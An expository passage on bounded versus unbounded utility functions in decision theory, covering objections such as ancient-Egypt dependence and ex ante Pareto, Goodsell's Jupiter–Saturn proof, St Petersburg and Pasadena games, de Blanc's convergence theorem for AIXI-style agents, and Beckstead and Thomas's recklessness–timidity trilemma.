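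Kosonen gives an example in which this dependence changes a decision. One option creates many happy lives if humanity's past was great, which is likely, and the other creates a few if it was mediocre, which is unlikely. Suppose utility follows the exponential formula above, and a great past contained 420 billion happy lives and a mediocre one ten billion. A billion more lives are then worth less than a thousandth of a chocolate bar if the past was great, while one more life is worth about 368,000 bars if it was mediocre. The second option is therefore better even if it has a 10% chance of creating one life and the first has a 90% chance of creating a billion.

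Any curved utility function can make remote facts matter, whether or not it is bounded. The health official from the earlier example can save one million people for certain, or toss a coin and save either 2.1 million or nobody. If her utility is the logarithm of the number of people who ever live happily, she should take the sure million if fewer than ten million others ever live happily, and the coin toss if more do. Her choice, too, might depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas say that they object only to an especially strange kind of dependence on remote facts, in which a vast benefit becomes trivial.

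Some bounded functions also avoid the simplest form of the objection. Under the exponential formula, adding a known number of past lives to every outcome shrinks all differences in utility by the same factor, so no choice changes. Helping a billion poor people adds less utility in a world with a glorious history, but so does every alternative. The past matters only if its size is uncertain and the results of the choice are linked to it, as in Kosonen's example. If misery can make total welfare negative, the exponential function falls without limit, so a function with both a floor and a ceiling cannot avoid the objection this way.

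### Worse for someone and better for nobody

Kosonen's main objection to bounded utility concerns ex ante Pareto, the principle that one option is better overall than another if it is at least as good a prospect for everyone and a better prospect for someone. She proves that anyone who ranks outcomes by total welfare, and gambles by the expected value of some bounded function of that total, must sometimes violate this principle.

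For example, let the utility of total welfare W be W/(1 + W), which never reaches 1. Alice can have a welfare of 1 for certain, or an even chance of 3 or ½. If she were the only person, the sure option would have a utility of 0.5 and the gamble an expected utility of about 0.54. Suppose the gamble is indeed better for Alice. Now suppose there are also other people, whose welfare doesn't depend on her choice. Their lives are good and their welfare totals 9 in the state where she would win, but it totals 0 in the state where she would lose.

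| Option | Total welfare if Alice would win | Total welfare if Alice would lose | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 10 | 1 | about 0.70 |
| Gamble | 12 | ½ | about 0.63 |

The gamble is still better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else, yet the sure thing now has the higher expected utility. Alice's winnings add less than her loss subtracts because she wins when total utility is close to its upper bound and loses when it is far below. The sure thing could still have the higher expected utility if the gamble also made everyone else slightly better off in both states, so a bounded function can rank the sure thing above a gamble that is better in prospect for every person.

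Giving Alice a different attitude to risk does not help. Suppose she can either keep her current welfare or take an even chance of raising or lowering it by one unit. If the gamble were at least as good overall whatever the welfare of everyone else, each extra unit of total welfare would have to add at least as much utility as the one before, so utility would have no upper bound. If keeping her current welfare were always at least as good overall, each unit lost would have to reduce utility by at least as much as the one before, so utility would have no lower bound. If utility has both bounds, then whichever option is better for Alice, the other is better overall at some level of welfare for everyone else.

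This result is closely related to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If expected utility describes both what is good for each person and what is good overall, and a Pareto principle links the two, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If everyone counts equally and there can be any number of people, the sum has no upper bound.

Harsanyi's theorem would strongly support unbounded utility if it did not rely on continuity, which unbounded utility violates in infinite gambles. Kosonen points out that defenders would need a version of the theorem without that axiom. She also notes that if each person's utility is bounded, the average view is bounded too and still satisfies the Pareto principle. But that view implies that adding people with miserable lives can be better than adding a larger number of people with happy lives, if the happy people would lower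 the average more.

A defender of bounds might answer that Alice's prospects are not all that matters, because her loss would come in the state where nobody else's life is any good. It is not obviously wrong to be more careful about such a state. This answer is harder to defend when everyone prefers the gamble.

### How defenders of bounds reply

Bounded utility is compatible with more lives always being better, although many of the objections to it seem to imply otherwise. A bounded function can preserve any numerical ranking of sure outcomes, just as x/(1 + x) ranks sums of money in the same order as ln x. The arctangent, for example, always increases but stays between −π/2 and π/2, or about −1.57 and 1.57. If N happy lives have a utility of arctan(N/k), for some positive constant k, another happy life always makes the world better, and worlds rank in the same order as they do by N.

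The difference appears only in gambles. A coin toss between nobody and any finite number of happy people has an expected utility below π/4, the utility of exactly k lives. If k is a trillion, a trillion happy lives for certain are better than any such coin toss. The reply therefore moves the dispute from what is good to how much risk is acceptable for the sake of it. A defender can agree that 99n lives are a far greater good than a chocolate bar and still say that the bar should decide a choice between gambles. People who found the verdict ridiculous will probably find it no less strange after this reply.

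A more direct reply is that goodness does level off. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* reports that when its author imagines an ideal world, each improvement seems to bring that world closer to an optimum, whether it adds more happy people or makes one person happier. Someone who valued only paperclips would find no such optimum, because each additional paperclip would improve the world as much as the last. The author allows that other people's values may not have one either.

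Introspection of this kind is weak evidence. Nobody can picture the difference between a trillion happy people and a quadrillion, so the imagined improvements might level off even if the real ones did not. One reader of the essay wondered whether a similar impression about a single life only reflects how people get used to pleasure. The same unreliability also weakens the other side's chocolate bar argument, which depends on a reaction to populations far beyond anyone's experience. Its defenders can say, though, that people don't need to grasp the total to see that saving 99 lives for every one already safe matters more than a snack.

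Another reader asked where the bound would lie. A bound that people might reach looks like a failure to care about large numbers, and one far out of reach makes no practical difference. The essay's author puts it very high, above the best future humanity can hope for but not wildly above it, and says the purpose is to clarify the theory, not to guide decisions. The reader who raised the point about pleasure also wanted a reason for diminishing returns other than that they get rid of the paradoxes.

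No source gives a principled value for k. For a person's own preferences, this is not a serious problem, since nobody expects a principle to determine whether someone's relative risk aversion is 1 or 2. It is a bigger problem for a moral theory, in which k would determine how many lives it takes before further ones hardly matter. The arguments from Savage's postulates and from dominance don't help to choose k, because they require only that there is some bound. Someone persuaded by them could make k so large that none of the objections arises at any population that could really exist. But Kosonen notes that a very high bound still lets tiny chances of vast goods dominate decisions, and preventing this is one of the main reasons for wanting a bound.

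### Jupiter and Saturn

The objections from ancient Egypt and from Alice rest on the attractive idea that the value of a gamble should depend only on what it offers the people it affects. Under one version of this idea, called anteriority, two gambles are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing in each, and the same chances of every level of welfare if they do exist. In 2021 Goodsell proved that anteriority is untenable, whether or not utility is bounded, because it conflicts with stochastic dominance. According to stochastic dominance, one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of goodness and more likely to reach some.

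The proof uses gambles that create happy people on Jupiter or Saturn.

1. Gamble A creates 2 Jovians with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on.
2. Gamble B has the same chances of the same numbers, but a fair coin then decides whether the new people are Jovians or Saturnians. The two groups are equally happy, so B is as good as A.
3. In gamble C, the coin instead decides whether to create both groups or neither. A Jovian who has an even chance of existing in B, once the number is settled, also has an even chance in C. The same goes for every Saturnian, so by anteriority C is as good as B.
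4. But C creates nobody with probability ½, 4 people with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. A gives the same chances, except that it creates 2 happy people where C creates nobody. By dominance, A is better than C.

Goodsell thinks anteriority should be rejected because the other steps are so hard to deny. He then presents a choice between B and C. God will randomly press a red or a blue button. The representative of Saturn sets the blue button to create Saturnians, and the representative of Jupiter must choose which button will create Jovians. Choosing red gives B and choosing blue gives C. Since B is better, the right choice on Jupiter depends on what happened on Saturn, although the planets never interact and no possible person's prospects are at stake. If Ramesses II had taken the place of Saturn's representative, the right choice would depend on what happened in ancient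 Egypt. Goodsell concludes that Parfit's objection is indecisive, and the same seems true of the version that critics use against bounded utility.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines the versions of the objection given by Wilkinson and by Beckstead and Thomas. Kosonen sets out a related proof that stochastic dominance is inconsistent with a general principle of ignoring whatever a choice does not affect.

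Unbounded utility has its own version of the trouble with Alice. Goodsell describes two gambles for Ann and Bob, whose total welfare determines how good an outcome is. In the first, they both receive 2 units of welfare with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. In the second, one of them, chosen by a fair coin, always receives 2, and the other receives 4 with probability ½, 8 with probability ¼, 16 with probability ⅛, and so on. Each person has the same chances of every level of welfare in both gambles. But the totals are 4, 8, 16 and so on in the first, and 6, 10, 18 and so on in the second, with the same probabilities. By dominance, the second gamble is better overall, though it is better for neither Ann nor Bob.

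The conflict is stronger if both people receive an extra half unit in every outcome of the first gamble. That gamble is now better for Ann and better for Bob, but its totals are 5, 9, 17 and so on, so the second gamble is still better overall. Kosonen objects to bounded utility because of this same result, that a gamble can be better for each person but worse overall.

One way to avoid the conflict is to limit how good a single life can be. Goodsell shows that anteriority is then consistent with dominance and unbounded total utility, as long as each gamble involves only finitely many possible people. This limit would defeat the argument from lifespans but not the argument from the number of lives.

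## Decision theories that keep utility unbounded

Any decision theory with unbounded utility has to deal with the St Petersburg game. Wakker's axioms allow people to leave the game unranked, while those in *Utility need not be bounded* include it as a special case and exclude more extreme games. Other defenders of unbounded utility argue that nobody really faces the game, or that expected utilities are always finite under sensible beliefs. Others extend expected utility theory so that it can rank such games.

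### How far to trust the offer

Jeffrey remarked that no bank could cover every prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the bank only has to cover the prize that comes up, which is always finite, and that a central bank could print the money. Jeffrey answered that inflation would make the largest prizes nearly worthless. This is a good answer if the prizes are money, but they could instead be pleasant experiences or years of life.

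Goodsell replies more generally that the player need not be sure of getting paid. Suppose the player thinks that after n tosses the bank has a 1 in n chance of paying, which is 1 in 10 for a debt of $1,024 and 1 in 40 for a debt of about $1.1 trillion. Toss n then adds 1/n dollars to the expected value instead of $1. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … still grows without limit, though it takes 12,367 tosses to reach 10.

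If the chance of payment is 1/n² instead, or one in 1,600 for the trillion-dollar debt, the game's expected value is only about $1.64. But if the bank promises 4^n dollars, and the player trusts it as much as before to pay a debt of any given size, the expected value is infinite again.

If the product of a prize's utility and its credibility never exceeds some fixed number, neither does the expected gain from any game of this kind. If the product has no limit, some list of prizes makes the expected utility infinite. A player whose utility is linear in money must therefore find a trillion dollars about a million times less credible than a million dollars. With log utility, a trillion dollars need only be about half as credible as a million, because its logarithm is only twice as large.

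Goodsell doubts that decision theory can guarantee even this. The number of happy lives is a physical quantity, like the mass of gold in the universe, and he thinks it optimistic to infer from a theory of choice that its expected value must be finite. He admits that coin tosses that decide the fate of unlimited numbers of people are plausible only on outlandish theological assumptions. But anyone who gives those assumptions a positive probability that doesn't depend on how the coin lands faces an infinite expectation.

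### Beliefs that keep the average finite

A blunter remedy is to allow only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. Frank Hong and Martin Smith reach a similar position from their view that whatever a person knows has probability 1. A player plausibly knows that a fair coin will land heads at least once in a hundred tosses, so a hundred tails in a row has probability zero, and there is a limit to the prize the player can win.

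Goodsell objects with the example of a dart thrown at a board. If the dart is certain to hit one of finitely many points, it would make sense to risk everything for a chocolate bar by betting that it will hit one of them, which is absurd. Otherwise, the board contains infinitely many separate regions that each have a nonzero probability of being hit. Suppose a gamble pays 1/p units of utility if the dart hits a region with probability p. Each region then adds 1 to the gamble's expected utility, which is therefore infinite.

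Banning all gambles with infinitely many outcomes also excludes harmless ones. Take the earlier example of someone who values each planet at one unit and thinks the universe has exactly n planets with probability 1/2^n. The easiest way to find the expected utility is to count the planets one at a time. There is certainly a first planet, there is a second with probability ½, a third with probability ¼, and so on. The expected number is therefore

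1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2.

These beliefs are extreme, since they put the chance of a thousand or more planets below one in 10^300. But much milder beliefs keep the average finite. If the chance of at least k planets is 1/k², then a thousand or more planets have one chance in a million, and the expected number is about 1.64. If the chance is 1/k, a thousand or more planets have one chance in a thousand, and the expected number is infinite. Even then, someone whose utility is the logarithm of the number of planets would have an expected utility of only about 0.79.

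A person with unbounded utility needs suitable beliefs about what could be created as well as about what exists. Suppose that the probabilities are 1/2^n again, and that someone hears of a machine that can turn n planets into n². Using it would raise the expected number from 2 to 6. A machine that turns n planets into 2^n would recreate the St Petersburg game, and even a one-in-a-trillion chance that it works would make the expected utility infinite. To keep expected utility finite, the person's beliefs must rule out such machines or make them less credible the more planets they would create.

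### De Blanc's theorem

This is impossible for some agents that rule out very little. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent whose environment takes in a whole number and returns another by a rule the agent does not know. The agent gives a positive probability to every rule that a computer program could follow and that fits the observations so far. These probabilities may be very small, but a program must be able to calculate a positive lower limit for each one from the rule's place in a numbered list. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal artificial agent, uses probabilities of this kind.

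De Blanc considers an agent whose utility depends on its environment's output. The paper proves that if the utility function is computable, meaning that a program can calculate it, expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

The reason is that a short program can produce an enormous number. Writing 10^10^10 instead of 10^10 takes only a few more symbols, so a rule containing the larger number is only slightly less probable, even though the number is vastly greater.

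1. Run the first x programs in the list on an untried input, ignoring any that never stop, and let B(x) be the largest output. No computable function F can always stay above B. If one did, someone could write a program that finds its own place p in the list and outputs F(p). That program is one of the first p, so B(p) would be at least F(p).
2. For each record-setting program, construct a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has observed. On the new input, it gives an outcome whose utility is at least as large as that program's output. (The utility may be positive or negative.)
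3. One divided by the probability of such a hypothesis is no greater than some computable function of x. B exceeds that function infinitely often, so infinitely many hypotheses have a utility that, multiplied by their probability, is at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

If wealth has no limit, this theorem applies to both logarithmic and log-log utility, because both are unbounded and a program can calculate them. However many times one takes the logarithm of B, the result still grows faster than the probabilities shrink.

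De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on everything it ever perceives. If, for any number, a program can eventually find some perceptions with utility above it and others with utility below it, then every plan has an undefined expected utility. De Blanc considers the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions the most questionable one, since it is like supposing that people care only about their perceptions of their families. The theorem may not hold for an agent that cares about the world itself.

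De Blanc lists other solutions, such as considering fewer hypotheses or adopting a utility function that no program can calculate. One such function is the length of the shortest program that could have produced the agent's perceptions, which is unbounded but can have a finite expectation. It is hard to see why anyone would value that. De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be to bound utility.

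Later work on AIXI bounds utility less directly. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows many utility functions but requires them to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference. If only finitely many things can happen at each step, every such function is bounded. Without continuity, there may be no best plan, for example when an agent should perform some action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step.

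### Penalizing high stakes

One proposed way around de Blanc's theorem is to make hypotheses less probable in proportion to their stakes. A hypothesis that would otherwise have probability w, and whose largest utility at stake is U, gets weight w/U. It then contributes at most w to the expected utility, however large U is. Since the original probabilities add up to 1, the sum of these contributions converges, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 doesn't change that. This extends the condition on trust in a bank's promises to every hypothesis about the world. The theorem doesn't apply to the new probabilities because no program can calculate a positive lower limit for them.

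The penalty makes beliefs depend on values, which is strange. Suppose one person values planets in proportion to their number and another values them by the logarithm of their number. Given the same evidence, the first must be far more skeptical than the second about a machine that makes planets. The penalty can also outweigh good evidence. If a machine could create 10^24 planets, the first person would need observations that are about 10^24 times more likely if it works than if it doesn't, just to cancel the penalty.

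McCutcheon (2021), in *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations*, reaches a similar conclusion for less arbitrary reasons. McCutcheon assumes that only so much utcan accrue in a given time, and that there is some chance that the expected utilities of all possible gambles have a common limit. McCutcheon then uses anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from one's own place among all observers, to set upper and lower limits on the value of gambles that supposedly have no expected utility. This works even if there is some chance that every such offer is honest. The assumption about time rules out arbitrarily large sudden prizes, but a long enough life can still be worth any amount.

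### Comparing gambles case by case

The other strategy is to allow the St Petersburg game and improve the theory. Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game uses the same coin and always pays one unit of utility more than the St Petersburg game. He observed that both games have infinite expected utility, so standard expected utility theory treats them as equally good, even though the Petrograd game is better.

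In 2008, Colyvan proposed subtracting before adding. In each possible case, take the difference between what the two gambles would give, multiply it by the probability of that case, and add up the results:

relative expected utility of A over B = p₁(a₁ − b₁) + p₂(a₂ − b₂) + p₃(a₃ − b₃) + …

A is better if the sum is positive. For Petrograd over St Petersburg, the sum is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. If Petrograd instead paid one unit less than St Petersburg when heads first came on toss 100, the sum would be 1 − 1/2^99. Petrograd would still be better, although neither game would be at least as good as the other in every case. When both gambles have finite expected utilities, Colyvan's rule ranks them the same way as the standard theory.

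The rule also helps with ordinary choices that might lead to strange gambles. Hájek and Smithson imagine someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food. If each dinner carries a tiny chance of leading to a game whose expected utility is undefined, then each dinner's expected utility is undefined too. But if the same game would follow in the same circumstances whichever dinner the person chose, its payoffs cancel when they subtract one dinner's utility from the other's in each circumstance.

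The rule gives no answer if the differences include both an infinite total gain and an infinite total loss. In an example by Martin Peterson, two games have the same ordinary prizes, but the first adds a free St Petersburg game if heads first comes on toss 2, and the second adds it if heads first comes on toss 3. The first game is clearly better because it gives twice the chance of the bonus. But the difference is infinite in favor of the first game if heads first comes on toss 2 and infinite in favor of the second if it first comes on toss 3, so the sum is undefined.

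A more ordinary example is a choice between two St Petersburg tickets that depend on different coins, where one ticket pays an extra unit. The tickets otherwise offer the same prizes with the same chances, so the one with the extra unit should be better. But the rule compares every possible result of one coin with every possible result of the other, which makes the gains and losses both infinite.

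Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, adds that Colyvan's rule requires the probabilities of the cases to be the same whichever gamble a person chooses, so it can't directly compare a game that uses a fair coin with one that uses a biased coin. Meacham's own theory pairs the prizes of two gambles to keep the differences small, instead of always pairing them by case. Under this theory, the ticket with the extra unit is better by one unit. The theory also respects stochastic dominance, which Meacham regards as about as certain as any principle of rational choice.

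### The Pasadena game

In 2004, Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described a game in which a fair coin determines the payoff, as in the St Petersburg game. The payoffs, measured in units of utility, include both prizes and penalties. They grow more slowly than the St Petersburg prizes, but the game is more confusing.

| First heads on toss | Chance | Payoff | Chance × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
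| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | about +2.67 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +6.4 | +1/5 |

In this order, the last column adds up to 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + … = ln 2, or about 0.69. Adding two losses after each gain gives a different answer:

1 − ½ − ¼ + ⅓ − 1/6 − ⅛ + … = ½ ln 2, or about 0.35.

Both sums include every term exactly once. Because the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses, the terms can be reordered to produce any total. Nover and Hájek imagine writing the payoffs on cards, dropping them and picking them up in a different order. The game is the same, so it is hard to see why its value should depend on the order of the cards.

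Colyvan's rule correctly implies that adding one unit to every payoff makes the game better by one unit. But it doesn't determine whether either version is better than not playing, because the differences between the game and a sure zero are just the payoffs. The standard axioms don't help much either. *Complex Expectations*, by Hajek and Nover, reports that Terrence Fine showed these axioms to be consistent with any finite values for the two versions, and even for the St Petersburg game.

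In *Strong and weak expectations* (2008), Kenny Easwaran considers what happens when someone plays the Pasadena game many times. If a player commits in advance to a large enough number of rounds, the average payoff per round is almost certain to be close to ln 2. Easwaran calls this the game's weak expectation and thinks ln 2 is a fair price. The expectation is weak because the average is not almost certain to approach ln 2 and stay there as play continues. A player who can decide after each round whether to stop can almost certainly make as large a profit as she likes, at any fixed price per round.

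This gives a reason for adding the terms in the original order, but it doesn't work for every game. Paul Bartha's Arroyo game has payoffs of +2, −3, +4, −5 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the same series as in the Pasadena game, but the Arroyo game has no weak expectation because very large payoffs are more likely. In the Pasadena game, the chance of a gain or loss larger than x, multiplied by x, shrinks to zero as x grows. In the Arroyo game, it stays close to 1, so a single payoff can upset the average however many times the game is played.

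A weak expectation also describes a long series of games, but the player may have only one chance to play. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one round is worth.

### Goodsell's axioms

Goodsell begins with principles instead of a formula. His theory, called DTU, assumes that every outcome has a finite utility and that utility has no upper or lower limit. It also includes these axioms:

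- Any two gambles are comparable, and the comparisons are consistent with each other.
- Every way of assigning outcomes to the results of an endless series of coin tosses is a gamble.
- Savage's sure-thing principle holds for finitely many events.
- Stochastic dominance holds, so two gambles with the same chances of the same utilities are equally good.

The theory omits the countable sure-thing principle. To see why, suppose that one St Petersburg game starts with the first toss of a coin and another starts with the second. If, counting from the second toss, the first heads comes on toss n, the later game pays 2^n. The earlier game pays 2 if the first toss was heads and 2^(n+1) if it was tails, so it is worth 2^n + 1 on average. The earlier game is better by one unit for every n, so the principle implies that it is better overall. But the two games have the same chances of the same prizes,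 so they must be equally good.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane draw the opposite conclusion from related examples and deny that gambles with the same chances of the same prizes are always equally good. Goodsell thinks this gives up too much.

He proves that his axioms are consistent by describing a ranking that satisfies them. The ranking sets a limit t and counts any utility above t as t and any utility below −t as −t, so every gamble has a finite expected utility. One gamble is better than another if its expected utility is higher for every sufficiently large t. With a limit of 1,024, for example, the St Petersburg game has an expected utility of 11 and Petrograd about 11.998, and Petrograd's remains higher at every larger limit.

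In some comparisons, the two gambles alternate in the lead forever. Goodsell settles these with an ultrafilter, a mathematical device that in effect determines which limits count. Suitable ultrafilters provably exist, but nobody can specify one completely, so the axioms allow a complete ranking of all gambles that nobody could write down.

The same test ranks Christiano's gamble J, whose parts are each worth 0 in one grouping and 1 in another. As the limit rises, J's value keeps moving between about ⅓ and ⅔, so J is better than the status quo but worse than a sure gain of 1. This conflicts with both groupings, but any theory that ranks J has to accept a conflict like this.

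DTU also weakens expected utility theory. It implies that gambles with finitely many outcomes are ranked by expected utility, but Goodsell proves that it neither implies nor rules out the same rule for gambles with infinitely many outcomes and finite expected utility. The planet example has an expected utility of 2, but with any limit on utility its value is slightly less than 2, so the ranking in the proof puts it below a sure 2. Other rankings that satisfy the axioms make the two equal. For the same reason, the axioms leave open whether the original St Petersburg game is worth exactly $4 to someone with log utility.

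Goodsell thinks this uncertainty is justified, because summing infinitely many contributions requires the same step from finite to infinite as the countable sure-thing principle, which he had to reject. Adding the usual rule as another axiom would be simpler, and he shows that this is consistent.

### Ord's infinite values

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Toby Ord (2025) wants to give each gamble a number as well as a ranking. He uses the hyperreals, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite and infinitely small ones. Endless sequences of ordinary numbers represent the hyperreals. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number that Ord calls ω, and 2, 4, 6, … represents 2ω. Two sequences represent the same number if they match in enough places, and an ultrafilter determines which sets of places are enough.

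To value an infinite sum, Ord takes the sequence of its running totals. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … is therefore ω, while 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω. For a gamble, he goes through the possible utilities in order and adds each one multiplied by its probability. The St Petersburg game has prizes at 2, 4, 8 and so on, each of which adds 1, so the running totals are

0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …

The value of the game is the base-2 logarithm of ω, rounded down. This is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. Unlike plain infinity, it allows ordinary arithmetic, so a 50% chance of playing is worth half as much as playing.

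The result depends on the order of addition, and adding up the same game toss by toss would give ω. Ord's order can also rank Petrograd, whose prizes are 3, 5, 9 and so on, below St Petersburg, even though Petrograd always pays more. At a utility of 8, the running total is 3 for St Petersburg and 2.75 for Petrograd, whose next prize is 9. At 9, Petrograd moves ahead with 3.875. St Petersburg is slightly ahead again at every later power of two and behind everywhere else, so an ultrafilter that treats the powers of two as a large enough set would make Petrograd worse.

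Ord acknowledges the related problem that doubling every prize does not reliably double the value. He suggests adding up the prizes from least to most valuable by moving along the scale of probability instead of the scale of utility. With this method, an extra unit in every outcome raises the value by one unit, apart from an infinitely small difference. He presents this as a promising direction but has not yet developed the theory.

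Russell and Isaacs argue that a St Petersburg ticket has no fair price, and they apply the argument to numbers of every kind, including hyperreals. Whatever value a theory gives the ticket, a sure outcome with that value would be better or worse than the ticket.

Such an outcome is easy to construct in Ord's theory. Consider an endless life with one unit of happiness on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and nothing good or bad on other days. Its running totals are the same as those of the St Petersburg game, so the two have exactly the same value under the theory. Yet the life contains infinite happiness and the game is certain to yield a finite amount, so someone who traded the life for the game would be sure to end up with less.

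Ord considers denying that any sure outcome can have one of these smaller infinite values, but such values arise naturally in his treatment of endless lives and infinite worlds. His best guess is that the principle behind the objection, ordinary dominance, fails in infinite cases. This concession is awkward because he also counts it as an advantage of hyperreals that they satisfy dominance in Pascal's wager.

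If every outcome has a finite utility, as with log utility and finite wealth, no such life exists and the objection is much weaker. The number is then used to compare gambles and doesn't have to match the value of any sure outcome. But Lin would still make her wasted trip, because her two unplayed tickets have the same value under both Ord's theory and Goodsell's.

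## Whether a tiny chance of an enormous good can beat a sure good

Theories with unbounded utility differ on the St Petersburg game, but most rank gambles with finitely many outcomes by expected utility, so they rank some tiny chance of an enormous good above a sure good. Aumann thought it very unreasonable to trade a long and happy life for a one-in-a-billion chance of something better. Beckstead and Thomas reach the same kind of trade by small steps, each of which seems reasonable.

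### The Devil's tickets

A dying woman has a ticket from God that is good for one more year of happy life. The Devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Ten times as much life for a 0.1% cut in probability seems an excellent trade, so she accepts. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
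|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 50% |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | about 1% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

The woman learns nothing until she has made all 50,000 trades, so together they amount to exchanging a sure year of life for almost certain death that night. By contrast, the Devil in van der Rijt's story settled each wager before offering the next, so his victim could have stopped while he was rich.

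### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how good gambles are must have one of three features:

- **Recklessness.** For any sure good, however great, and any chance above zero, however small, some finite prize is so large that the small chance of it is better than the sure good.
- **Timidity.** However strictly one defines a slight cut in probability, there is some good and some slight cut in the chance of getting it that no finite prize can make up for.
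- **Non-transitivity.** A first gamble can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

To see why, suppose that a theory is not timid. Then there is some slight cut in probability, say 0.1%, that a large enough prize always makes up for. A chain of 27,618 such cuts lowers the probability from certainty to below one in a trillion, and each ticket is better than the one before. If the theory is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, which is recklessness. If a large enough prize makes up only for cuts of one in a million, the chain needs about 27.6 million steps, but the result is the same.

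This argument doesn't multiply probabilities by utilities, so it also applies to people who reject expected utility theory. In Lara Buchak's alternative, for example, cautious people can give a chance of winning less weight than its probability. If the weight is the square of the probability, a one-in-a-million chance counts as only one in a trillion. But a prize with a million times the utility makes up for that, so Buchak's theory is still reckless unless utility has an upper bound.

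Few people want to give up transitivity. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before it, but the first to the last, would pay a small fee for each trade and another fee to get the first ticket back. Beckstead and Thomas concede that their paradox gives some support to non-transitivity, though they are not inclined to accept it.

### Which utility functions are reckless

People who maximize expected utility are reckless exactly when their utility has no upper bound, and timid exactly when it has one. Without a bound, some prize is always large enough to make up for a small chance of winning it, which is recklessness. With a bound, if getting nothing has a utility of 0 and a good has a utility above 99.9% of the bound, no larger prize can make up for a 0.1% cut in the chance of winning. This is timidity, and it holds for even smaller cuts when the good's utility is closer to the bound.

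The table shows how many of the Devil's trades a person would accept under each of four utility functions, where t is the number of further years of life.

| Utility of t years | Trades accepted out of 50,000 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| t | all | reckless |
| √t | all | reckless |
| ln(1 + t) | 999 | reckless |
| t/(t + 100) | 5 | timid |

The logarithmic player stops when the chance of winning is still about 37%, but only because the Devil's prizes no longer grow fast enough. Stopping there seems fairly sensible, yet a slightly larger increase would tempt the player to continue, and some prize would always be large enough. Under this function, a one-in-a-trillion chance of living about 10^(2 × 10^12) years is better than a hundred years for certain. By contrast, the timid player stops at a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years and would refuse the sixth trade even if the Devil offered endless life.

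The same distinction applies to bad outcomes. Someone is negatively reckless if they would accept any amount of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of sufficiently more. A person with utility −1/x is timid about gains in wealth and reckless about losses, while a person with utility ln x is reckless about both.

### Caution near the ceiling

Timidity may seem reasonable when a person is already almost certain to get something wonderful. Beckstead and Thomas show that it also affects choices where the original prize is unlikely. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and the utility of saving N lives is N/(N + 10). The raffle has an expected utility of about 0.09901. A 9.9% chance of saving any larger number has an expected utility below 0.099, so it is worse than the raffle no matter how many lives it could save.

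The raffle now changes in stages. In the first stage, a win saves 10,000 people, except that one win in a hundred saves only 999. Each later stage multiplies the usual number by ten and lowers the exceptional number by one. After 1,000 stages, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people, and otherwise no one is saved. Every stage seems a great improvement on the one before, so by transitivity the last raffle should be better than the first.

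A person with this utility function accepts the first five stages and refuses the sixth, which would raise the number saved from 100 million to a billion in the usual case and lower it from 995 to 994 in the exceptional case. One extra life in the exceptional case adds more expected utility than 900 million extra lives in the usual case, even though the usual case is 99 times as likely. This function levels off implausibly early, but a higher ceiling would only move the problem to larger numbers, because every bounded function has a point at which something similar happens.

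### Long shots under a ceiling

With a very high ceiling on utility, timidity sets in only at very large stakes, but some long shots still beat sure goods. Suppose that saving N lives has a utility of 10^12 × N/(N + 10^12), so that one life is worth about 1 unit and no number of lives is worth more than a trillion units. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion people then has an expected utility of 500, so it is better than saving 499 people for certain. The ceiling would have to be below about 500 billion for the 499 sure lives to be better than a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of people. Ruling out less extreme long shots would require a much lower ceiling.

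Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, shows that some long shots are still worth taking even if utility has a low ceiling. A simple version of his argument uses a lottery with a million equally likely numbers, where a million people will live whichever number comes up. Someone proposes a change: one more person will live on every number, but a million fewer will live if the number is 1. Those who dislike long shots might welcome this, since it gives up a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million people to save one for certain. The next change does the same with number 2, and so on. After a million changes, each number has gained a million people and lost a million, so the lottery is the same as at the start.

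At some point, even a person with bounded utility must think that a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million people is at least as good as saving one for certain. The same is true of longer odds if the lottery has more numbers. The exception is someone who thinks an outcome can be so good that nothing would improve it, a view Tarsney finds implausible.

### Pascal's mugging

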